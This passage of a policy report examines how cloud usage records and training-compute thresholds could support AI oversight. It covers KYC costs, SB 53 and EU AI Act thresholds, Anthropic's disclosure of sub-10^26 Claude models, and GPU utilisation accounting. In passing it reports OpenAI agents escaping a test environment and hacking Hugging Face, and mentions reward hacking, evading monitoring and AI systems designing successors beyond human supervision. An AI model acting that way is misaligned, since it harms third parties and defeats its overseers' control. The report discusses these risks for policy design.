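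Setting up the system is harder for small companies. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and upwards of $1 million. The Commerce Department considered exempting small companies but refused, arguing that attackers could use them to reach the wider network. That reasoning applies to hacking, where one cheap server may be enough, but it is much weaker for large-scale training, because a small web host doesn't have the chips. A threshold as low as the 750 or so H100s in the November 2026 export rule would still affect some fairly small specialist clouds. At the price Scher and colleagues give, those chips cost about $23 million, so a $1 million compliance system would add roughly 4%.

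Identity checks account for most of the official cost estimate. In the high estimate, running and updating them makes up about 84% of the total, while handling reports about foreign customers and resellers makes up about 9%. A rule confined to large clusters would therefore avoid most of the cost that companies complained about in 2024.

Large companies can absorb such costs more easily, so some critics suspect they welcome regulation. Microsoft only partly fits this suspicion, because it proposed KYC checks for advanced AI in 2023 but opposed much of the Commerce Department's version. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reports that the company wanted to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and collect as little data as possible.

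The word "ineffective" reflects a wider doubt that identity checks would achieve anything. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security had concluded in 2023 that they were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers and might enlarge the market for stolen identities. Both trade groups relied heavily on this finding. It is good evidence about hackers, who can rent a server for a few hours with someone else's card, but much weaker evidence about a customer who needs thousands of chips for months and has to negotiate with a sales team. Still, the Megaspeed case suggests that a big buyer can also leave officials unsure who the real users are.

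### Whether customers would leave

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicted that intrusive checks would discourage people from using American services or "drive them to non-U.S. providers". Business customers would have the strongest reason to leave, since they would have to disclose who owns them and keep that information up to date. Some might move to providers more open to pressure from foreign governments, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. This risk was a serious weakness in the 2024 proposal, which did not cover independent foreign competitors.

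Chip and cloud companies made a similar argument about the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. Ned Finkle, a vice president of Nvidia, called the rule a "sweeping overreach" that would do nothing for American security, according to TechTarget. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that limiting how many chips countries such as India, Switzerland and Israel could buy would give China "a strategic advantage", according to GZERO Media's *Did Biden’s chip rules go too far?* Both companies had sales at stake, and they objected mainly to caps and licences, which push buyers towards other suppliers far more than requests for information do.

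The November 2026 rule applies to American chips wherever they are, so a restricted company can't avoid it by moving from an American cloud to a Singaporean one that uses the same Nvidia GPUs. Export law normally exempts foreign-made goods with only a small share of American parts, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the exemption doesn't apply if the seller knows the equipment is for a data centre covered by the rule. A customer trying to avoid the rule would need non-American chips, such as Huawei's.

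Malaysia will be an early test of whether stricter rules drive business away. Data centres made up 35.2% of the investment it approved between January and September 2026, worth about 123.5 billion ringgit. One analyst, Tan, forecast in the first weeks of the US rule, before the February licence deadline, that the new rules would delay some projects but not change the underlying demand.

Tracking chips across borders causes political problems because it puts foreign companies under American supervision. Allies noticed this even when the rules were milder. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission, which complained that President Biden's 2023 order helped in "reinforcing American dominance".

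### From a report to a licence

Some critics fear that a requirement to inform the government will become a requirement to get its permission. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the Commerce Department that the department could not require everyone "in effect to get a license to use the Internet."

The 2024 proposal gave some support to this fear. Besides requiring identity checks and AI reports, it would have let the Commerce Secretary restrict or ban particular cloud accounts if there were reasonable grounds to think someone was using them for malicious cyber activity. The department also planned to define which AI models counted in a later notice, apparently without public comment, so it could have widened the reporting duty on its own. Companies could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but CCIA objected that the department could withdraw it at any time, without notice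 or a right of appeal.

Export policy has since moved in the direction the critics feared, with the Commerce Department going from asking for information to requiring permission in under three years. In January 2024 it sought reports on foreign training runs. By November 2026 it required licences to supply overseas data centres that rent large numbers of chips to Chinese-owned companies. The later rule did not grow out of the earlier one, which never took effect, and it covers only customers from restricted countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that President Trump has recently talked about restricting American companies' own data centres abroad, though it is unclear what he intends.

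Reporting rules don't always lead to licensing. American banks have reported large cash transactions since the 1970s, and their customers still don't need a licence to withdraw $10,000. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models also ended up milder than it began. The Internet Governance Project says officials had considered something like the approval system for medicines. The final version only lets developers volunteer their models for government review, for up to 30 days instead of the 90 first proposed. The group still dislikes having security agencies review a communications technology before its release.

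Its main historical example is encryption. The US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and tried for decades to keep strong versions from civilians, partly to protect its own ability to spy. The policy failed, and strong encryption is now standard on ordinary phones, but the example shows how long a government may try to control a general-purpose technology after treating it as a weapon.

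Bernabei and colleagues cite a more recent case, from 2016, in which the FBI tried to make Apple help it get into an iPhone that had belonged to a suspected terrorist in San Bernardino. Apple fought the demand in court, and the FBI then paid an outside party to break into the phone before a judge could rule, so the case did not settle whether the government can force a company to give such help. A chip maker that could read usage data from its customers' GPUs, or switch them off, might face similar demands.

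Political pressure is the hardest danger to rule out by careful drafting. In his interview with Hendrix, Mueller cited the Trump administration's actions against Harvard, law firms, broadcasters and student protesters. He also criticised the Biden administration for treating internet policy as a matter of national security. None of these cases involved computing records, but they are evidence that an administration may use its legal powers against people it dislikes, and an AI developer that depends on a few cloud contracts would be an easy target. CCIA feared that other governments would copy the American rule to find dissidents and journalists. A high threshold would protect those people because they don't rent thousands of GPUs, but a developer out of favour with the government would still be exposed.

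A law could restrict officials' use of the records to stated purposes, require a warrant for detailed logs and allow companies to appeal to a court. These safeguards work as long as the government obeys the courts and the legislature doesn't repeal them. People who expect neither condition to hold will not consider any version of the scheme safe.

### What the critics would accept

Most of the trade groups' objections concern the design of the rules, and several groups suggested alternatives. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed reports on advanced models and large computing clusters. CCIA (2024) supported the plan in its comments and asked for less frequent reports and better safeguards. The plan was much narrower than the scheme for cloud customers,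 and CCIA's tone was correspondingly milder.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted the cloud proposal withdrawn, but it also listed the minimum changes it would want. These included "safe harbours", steps that would protect a provider from penalties if it followed them. It argued that without them, the threat of a $250,000 fine for each violation would push providers into collecting far more data than they needed. It also wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's own statement about whether it was training a large model, because it said they "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads". A statement alone would not expose a customer who lied, but the provider could check it against the customer's bills, and a false statement might give prosecutors grounds to act.

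CCIA preferred to exempt providers that run good programmes against abuse of their services. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* describes a version in which companies would qualify through a shared consortium, which might spare small providers from each building a system. Such an exemption would suit the original aim of stopping hackers better than it suits AI oversight, because these programmes look for fraud and attacks, and a company that secretly trains a very large model may commit neither. In any case, the exemption in the 2024 proposal did not cover the AI reports.

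None of these changes would satisfy Mueller, who objects to national governments taking charge of a global technology. He would rather build international institutions outside their control, like ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names. The US government eventually agreed to give up its oversight of ICANN. Mueller admits he doesn't yet know what an equivalent for AI would look like. His group once tried to set up a neutral international organisation to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found it easier to design one than to get rival states to commit to it.

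## Is the amount of training computation the right trigger for reporting?

A high threshold addresses many of the objections about privacy and cost, because it exempts nearly every company. Lawmakers still have to decide what to measure and where to set the threshold. Most have chosen the total number of operations used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26. Usage logs suit that measure fairly well, since they already record chips and hours. But in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed those models, some of which had advanced the frontier.

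### Thresholds in law and in draft

| Rule | What triggers a duty | Who reports, and to whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if it learns mainly from biological sequence data; having a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second | Developers and cluster owners, to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
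| Commerce Department proposal (US, September 2024) | The same 10^26 and 10^20 lines, for work under way or planned within six months | Developers and cluster owners, to the Commerce Department every quarter | Never became final |
| AI Act (EU) | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP | The model's provider, to the European Commission | In force; duties for these models began in August 2025 |
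| SB 53 (California) | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties if the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million | Developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services and the public | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Large developers, to the state | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Similar to California's | Large developers, to the state | Enacted |
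| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senators Hawley and Blumenthal) | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Developers, to the US Department of Energy | Bill, introduced September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | Reportedly what a model can do | Developers, under federal law | Bill, revised November 2026 |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act would set a national minimum standard and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves.

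The cluster rule in Executive Order 14110 measured how fast a group of machines could calculate, so an owner had to report the machines even if it never trained anything on them. Its threshold of 10^20 operations a second is the combined speed of about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit calculations. The November 2026 export rule also measures capacity, but its threshold is about 750 H100s.

The other thresholds are based on the total number of operations in a training run. Larkmoor Systems, the invented customer in the sample log entry, had 3,584 H100s on one job from 21 February 2026. If those chips kept running at 41% of their peak speed, the job would pass 10^23 operations in about 19 hours, 10^25 in mid-May and 10^26 in the spring of 2028. Larkmoor would therefore have to notify the European Commission if it offered the model in Europe, but California's rule would not apply for two years. The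 log could support either rule, but not the biological one, which depends on the training data.

California also relies on developers to calculate their own training computation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main duties under SB 53, and none requires developers to tell the state how many operations they used. A company that believes it is below the threshold has nothing to file. Officials who doubted the company's figure would need other evidence, such as a cloud company's bills.

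### Why regulators count training operations

Heim, who also worked on the proposals for cloud companies, makes the fullest argument for this measure with Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They begin with scaling laws, the finding that models trained by similar methods make fewer prediction errors as computation grows. Lower error tends to go with greater ability. A more able model can do more damage if somebody misuses it, and more people will depend on it, so its failures matter more.

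The practical advantages matter just as much to their argument. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so a regulator can learn about a large model before it exists. The figure takes little work to calculate. Because computation costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies. A cloud company can also check the figure without seeing the customer's code or data.

Heim and Koessler add that the threshold is hard to get around because a developer who uses less computation gets a weaker model. This is true only while methods stay the same. They knew methods were improving but expected the link between computation and ability to weaken gradually.

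They would use the figure as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, not as a measure of danger, and would base the developer's safeguards on the results of the examination. EU law works roughly like this. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing one.

This answers much of the criticism. If the filter flags some harmless models, such as a large one with narrow uses, the next stage will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because that model never reaches the next stage. The objections that matter are those about missed dangerous models, and they have grown stronger since 2024.

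### Work that the count leaves out

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds and how existing laws use them. They have a point about using thresholds as a filter, but she seems closer to right about obsolescence.

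In 2025 Epoch AI explained the technical reasons in an essay written with staff of Google DeepMind, a developer that such thresholds cover. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, 90% to 99% of the computation that went into a model was used for pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. More pre-training reliably produced a better model, so the amount of computation could serve as a measure of ability. Developers now get much of their improvement in other ways.

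**Reinforcement learning.** After pre-training, a developer can have the model attempt problems and reward it for good answers. The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training of this kind and more time to think. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much computation as pre-training. Both that amount and the link between the two models are uncertain, and some of the gain came from thinking longer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much computation as its pre-training.

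Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because later stages usually added about 1% and at most about 14%. That advice is now outdated. In 2025 the computation used for this kind of reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch AI thought it could soon make up most of the total. California's definition also counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning, but it doesn't account for some operations adding far more ability than others.

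In distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training computation. If that ratio held for a modern model, which is uncertain, a teacher trained with 10^27 operations could produce a student with 3 × 10^25, well under California's threshold. If one company owns both models, the teacher still brings that company under the law. But a company that imitates someone else's teacher benefits from computation that doesn't appear in its own records.

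**Synthetic data and reward models.** Developers increasingly use one model to write training material for another. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, this took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The EU counts this computation, but Executive Order 14110 did not. Neither counts the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, although developers may generate millions of answers to build one.

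A finished model can do more if it has a web browser, a place to run code or more time to work on each problem. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a much better programmer this way, without additional training. The amount of training computation therefore doesn't capture these gains.

A wider definition of training computation could include most of the work done before release. Usage logs would help, because chips are billed the same way whether they generate synthetic data, run a teacher model or train a new one. But nobody knows how much each kind of computation contributes to a model's abilities, or how they combine, so an accurate total could still be a poor guide to what the model can do.

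Epoch AI wants to keep the measure. Its essay notes that developers allocate computation before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and it is comparable between companies. Epoch AI also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the biggest budgets.

### The Claude models below 10^26

That expectation now needs some qualification. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on several generations of Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training computation and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. His comments are summarised in a Chinese news report,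 IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The low figure therefore isn't the result of counting only pre-training.

Anthropic didn't say which models were under the line. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from prices and hardware, guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below it. He thought the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it. He had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26, but now considered a quarter of that, about 7.5 × 10^25, which is between the EU's line and California's.

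If he is right, SB 53 would still have covered Anthropic, because the law applies to any developer that trains, or starts to train, even one model above 10^26. Because its revenue is above $500 million, Anthropic would have to publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. But the law requires a transparency report before release only for models above that threshold, so Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without one, including some of the best available. Under a rule like Executive Order 14110, Anthropic would not have had to tell the government that it was training them.

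The gap would be wider for a company that had only efficient models. A developer with methods as good as Anthropic's could build a model close to the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, and it would not have to report anything to California. That model might be just as dangerous as one from a developer that had wasted half its computation.

OpenAI's GPT-5 was an earlier sign of this than Claude. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 had used less pre-training computation than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had followed the earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations and at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 GPUs the company had for all its work. OpenAI had found cheaper ways to improve a model. Heim and Koessler had expected that reducing computation would make a model less capable, but developers have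 been reducing it for ordinary commercial reasons and getting better models.

The trend may partly reverse as companies finish larger data centres. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to bigger training runs, and Nesov thinks that Anthropic's next very large model could take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. A reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would cover runs like these, but it would cover fewer and fewer of the later models that match them with less computation. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 can cut the computation needed to a third. If so, a model equal to one that had needed 3 × 10^26 operations would need only 10^26 and would no longer exceed the threshold.

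#### Would a lower line be enough?

McCandlish favours a lower threshold. His company, Anthropic, supported SB 53's 10^26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Companies rarely ask for a rule that covers more of their own products, which counts in the proposal's favour. He also acknowledged that publishing the figures has a commercial cost, since laboratories normally keep them secret.

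That secrecy makes it hard to choose a threshold well. The legislators who chose 10^26 used outside estimates that were apparently too high for Anthropic, a leading developer. Amazon and Google rent Anthropic most of its chips, and their records could have corrected those estimates earlier, at least roughly.

Lowering the training-compute threshold to 10^25 would not close every gap in California's law, SB 53, because it would not change the law's definition of an incident. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials found the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish reportedly blamed the law's reliance on training compute. But *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*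 (CalMatters, 2026) attributes the gap to the law's high bar for what counts as an incident, such as deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

### How many models would cross a fixed line

A lower threshold covers more models, and the number above a fixed threshold will rise as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26 (both 90% ranges). It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before, so a threshold written for a handful of companies would gradually cover many more.

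The forecast depends on how much computation earlier models used, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some public estimates were too high. If other developers also used less computation than estimated, fewer models will cross either threshold than forecast. That would give a regulator little reassurance, because the other models would stay below the thresholds because they were trained efficiently, not because they were weak.

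Whether 306 models is too many depends on what developers must do once a model crosses the line. An agency could easily read 306 short notifications over several years; FinCEN receives millions of reports a year. But it would struggle to have outside experts examine 306 models thoroughly. This supports Heim and Koessler's two-stage approach, in which every developer over the line files a short notice and only the few models that seem to need expensive tests undergo them.

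They also see reasons to move the threshold in both directions. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because models will need less computation to reach the same ability. The authority should raise it if tests show that models of a certain size pose little risk, or if it begins to cover small companies. Society may also get better at withstanding misuse, which would be another reason to raise it. Because a legislature can't easily adjust a number written into a statute, it would be better to let an agency revise the threshold, though the critics of the 2024 proposals disliked exactly that kind of discretion.

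### Other triggers, and what logs could contribute

| Trigger | When someone can measure it | What usage logs could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of training compute | Roughly before training, fully afterwards | An upper limit from chip-hours; a closer figure if the provider can tell which jobs belong to the model |
| Training compute relative to the largest run so far | Once the authority knows the largest run | The same, but for every leading developer |
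| Capacity of a cluster | When the operator builds it or rents it out | Nearly all of it |
| A company's total compute | Continuously | Most of it, by adding up bills and in-house records |
| Compute spent on having AI systems do AI research | Continuously | The total, but not what or who is directing the work |
| Revenue | Once a year | Nothing |
| Tested capability | After at least part of the training | Nothing |

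#### A line that moves with the frontier

A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run to date, instead of setting a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year until 2028, a steady workload for a small agency.

The authority would have to know how big the largest run was. Developers don't publish that figure, so it would need reports or provider records from all of them before it could announce the threshold. A competitor's larger run could also move the threshold while a company was still carrying out the run it had planned.

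A relative threshold also stops covering older levels of ability. Suppose the largest run in 2028 takes 10^28 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 would be exempt, even if it could do everything that had worried regulators two years before. This may be acceptable if defences have improved by then, but a dangerous ability doesn't become safe because a rival has a bigger model. An efficient developer would also stay under a relative threshold as easily as a fixed one.

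Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in method. In principle, this would deal with the Claude problem. They consider it a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. Logs would supply only the unadjusted number of operations.

#### Counting the company's chips

A rule could also be based on a company's total computing use instead of on individual models. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in December 2025 was 1.19 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, that many H100s could do 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. A threshold on single models can therefore exclude nearly all of a company's computing, including the experiments that produce better algorithms.

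A test based on a company's total computing power is difficult to avoid by training more efficiently, because developers tend to use the computation they save for other work. It also avoids the argument over whether distillation, synthetic data and reward models count toward a model's training total. Billing records are enough to estimate the computing power of a company that rents its chips, but Google and Meta would have to count their own chips.

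But it would also catch companies whose large clusters do other work, and safety tests would be pointless for them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to separate the computing that improves AI from the rest. They want to limit the first kind, which is more drastic than requiring companies to report it, but both policies need a definition. The simplest definition counts everything an AI company does. They prefer to leave out some safety research and work for outside customers, so that companies can go on doing both. In doubtful cases they would count the activity, because a company under a limit will claim that as much of its work as possible falls outside it. A log can show how much computing these activities use, but it identifies most of them only by the company's own label.

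California may soon face the same problem. In November 2026 the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations that would need legislation to take effect (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). One of them would make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that the state could cap that amount. The fear is that AI systems will begin to design their successors faster than people can supervise them. A threshold based on the size of a single training run is badly suited to this danger, which comes from thousands of smaller experiments. But GPU bills don't show whether an engineer or an AI agent started an experiment.

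Revenue is the easiest of these measures to check, since tax authorities and auditors already check it. SB 53 sensibly uses it to spare small developers the heavier duties. Revenue alone would be a bad test because it would miss a start-up that had raised several billion dollars and could train a frontier model before it had anything to sell. It would also cover companies with no frontier model, such as a profitable supermarket chain.

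#### Testing what the model can do

The obvious way to learn whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a power company is to test it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that Governor Newsom commissioned, leaned toward this approach. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, it recommended going beyond simple computation thresholds and considering a model's performance on benchmarks, its number of commercial users and its level of risk. Three months later, the state still used a computation threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53.

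Heim and Koessler agree that capability is a better guide to risk than training computation, but they object that nobody can test for it until the model at least partly exists, and that good tests need experts. A developer that had to report only models with dangerous abilities would also have a reason not to look very hard for those abilities. Some measure that is easier to apply therefore has to determine who must run the tests.

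OpenAI has proposed a measure between computation and capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories compare pre-training loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each would agree not to pass certain levels until it could understand and monitor its models better. Loss reflects improvements in pre-training methods, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by training more efficiently, as it can when the measure is a count of operations.

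But loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on an index of model ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more able o3. Kaplan also warns that companies could learn to manipulate the loss figure, and that a limit on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to earn rewards in ways nobody intended.

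Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also points out that loss is hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the test text and on how the model divides that text into pieces, and both vary between developers. He still finds the measure useful. To use it, a regulator would need access to the model and a standard test, and a cloud company's records would not help.

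Kaplan would rather combine several checks: tests of a model's abilities after all training is complete, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. California's November recommendations also include ongoing assessments by licensed independent organisations with access to the models.

If auditors were already working inside AI companies, choosing a trigger would be easier. The law would only have to identify which companies should have auditors, rather than predict from a number of operations which models need attention. A company's total computing would be a better basis for that decision than the size of any single training run. A cloud company could supply most of the evidence from its bills, without working out which model each chip was helping to train. The threshold of 10^25 operations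 could remain as a backstop for a company with modest resources that puts nearly all of them into one large model.

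## Can records show how much computation a customer used?

Whether a rule looks at a company's total computing or at a single training run, someone has to convert chips and hours into a number of operations. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The formula is:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × average utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Heim and Koessler give the example of one A100, the H100's predecessor, running for a week. Its 16-bit peak is 312 trillion operations a second, so it could do at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in those 604,800 seconds. At 40% utilisation, it would do about 7.5 × 10^19.

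A cloud company's bills show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and NVIDIA publishes its chips' peak speeds. Utilisation is harder to determine because it depends on the customer's program.

### Estimates from bills and from measurements

Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways to estimate how much computation a customer used. A theoretical estimate uses the bills and an assumed utilisation figure. An empirical estimate uses readings from the hardware, such as how often the tensor cores were active. The table shows both estimates for Larkmoor's sample log entry for 3 March.

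| Records used | Assumption | Operations that day |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | All 4,096 chips at their 8-bit peak for 24 hours | 7.0 × 10^23 |
| Bills | The same, at their 16-bit peak | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| Job scheduling | The 85,120 GPU-hours of the main job, at the 16-bit peak | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| Job scheduling and telemetry | The same, with tensor cores active 41% of the time | 1.2 × 10^23 |

The first figure is the most computation that all of Larkmoor's jobs together could have done on these chips, so no single job can have done more. Even a provider that knows nothing about the jobs can rule out that a customer crossed a reporting threshold if the customer's maximum is below it. But the provider has to calculate that maximum for the chip's fastest number format. The 16-bit figure is a limit only for 16-bit work, and a customer could exceed it by using shorter numbers.

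The provider can use what it knows about its own network to lower the maximum. If a customer rents 4,000 chips in each of two buildings with no fast link between them, a single training job probably used no more than 4,000.

Estimates of computation based on bills can be far too high. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA team's review of a group of the company's own clusters. Training jobs there averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, while the team considered 35% to 50% healthy. A provider that assumed 40% for those jobs would have estimated about twice as much computation as they actually performed.

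Heim and Koessler don't think the lack of a standard method matters much, because the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 50% error equals less than four months of growth. This argument is good when the aim is to pick out the few customers worth examining, but weaker when a developer's model is close to a legal threshold, as several of Anthropic's 2026 models may have been.

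### How many chips it takes to reach 10^26

Suppose a developer wants to do 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster has to average 1.29 × 10^19 operations a second. An H100 with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 34% averages 336 trillion, so the developer needs about 38,000 of them.

Heim and colleagues, who also assume 90 days and 34%, give a figure of around 60,000. They don't state the peak speed they used, but 60,000 chips implies about 630 trillion operations a second, well below the H100's rated 16-bit speed. The result depends heavily on such assumptions:

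| Peak operations per second | Utilisation | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 630 trillion (implied by Heim and colleagues) | 34% | 60,000 |
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 34% | 38,000 |
| 1,978 trillion (8-bit) | 34% | 19,000 |
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 20% | 65,000 |

A provider that uses chip counts to decide which customers to examine could miss some who use a lot of computation. For example, if it examined only customers with at least 60,000 H100s, it would overlook one with 40,000, who could pass 10^26 operations in 86 days.

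### How long 12 million TPP takes

Dividing the November 2026 export rule's limit of 12 million TPP by 16 gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, chips with that combined speed would do 3 × 10^17 operations a second, so they would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. With 8-bit numbers, both times would halve.

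A customer can therefore exceed the export limit but have no realistic prospect of training a model large enough to fall under California's law. A cluster can also be too small for a capacity rule but big enough for a very large training run. For example, a cluster with half the speed at which Executive Order 14110 required reporting would have been exempt, but at 40% utilisation it could do 10^26 operations in about two months.

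### Why a busy chip may be doing little work

NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines the reading that operators call "GPU utilisation" as the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU. This is not the utilisation in the formula, because a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory can still count as busy.

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured the difference in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. When a chip worked on one piece of text at a time, the NVIDIA GPUs reported being busy 40% to 55% of the time but calculated at about 1% of their peak rate. With 128 pieces at a time, the chips reached 28% to 44% of their peak, and the NVIDIA GPUs reported being busy close to 90% of the time. An AMD chip reported 100% throughout. These were small models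 on single chips, and a developer paying for thousands of GPUs would not tolerate 1%. But the error is large even in a well-run job, since using Larkmoor's 98% instead of its 41% would make the estimate 2.4 times the correct figure.

Tensor-core activity is a much better guide, but it has to be corrected for clock speed. GPUs slow their clocks to limit heat and power use, and a slower chip does fewer operations per second even if its tensor cores are active for the same share of cycles. In one test by Pedersen and colleagues, an H100 doing continuous 16-bit arithmetic averaged 1,352 megahertz, or 74% of the tensor cores' maximum. If Larkmoor's chips had run that slowly, they would have done 0.9 × 10^23 operations on 3 March, not 1.2 × 10^23. The real figure is probably between the two, since a job that uses the tensor cores less than half the time draws less power and can run at a faster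 clock.

Pedersen and colleagues compared the corrected reading with developers' own utilisation figures for 608 training jobs on H100s. Both averaged about 25%. For individual jobs, the two differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, but by less than 5 points for every group of jobs with more than 700 GPUs. This is encouraging because oversight mostly concerns large jobs. But all the jobs came from one NVIDIA research group, which had no reason to disguise its work.

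A provider that can't take readings inside the chip may have to estimate computation from power use. Enskat and Wiesner found that power rises roughly in a straight line with the amount of calculation, although each type of chip needs its own calibration. On an A100, each extra percentage point of peak speed added about 4.5 watts, and predictions of power were wrong by 11% on average. For a chip drawing 300 watts, that is an error of 33 watts, or about 7 percentage points of peak speed. The average error across the six chips fell from around 10% to around 1% when they accounted for number format and the amount of text processed at once, but a cloud company doesn't normally know either.

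High power use is weak evidence of a large amount of computation, because chips that were mostly waiting for memory also drew a lot of power. Chips doing just over 1% of their possible calculations still used around 60% as much power as when they worked on 128 pieces of text.

### Shorter numbers

Number format matters more on newer chips than on the H100. On NVIDIA's GB200, 4-bit operations are up to four times as fast as 16-bit ones. The tensor-core reading shows only that the circuits were active, not which format they used. Larkmoor's 41% could mean 1.2 × 10^23 operations with 16-bit numbers or 2.5 × 10^23 with 8-bit numbers, so the provider would have to ask which format was used or report a range.

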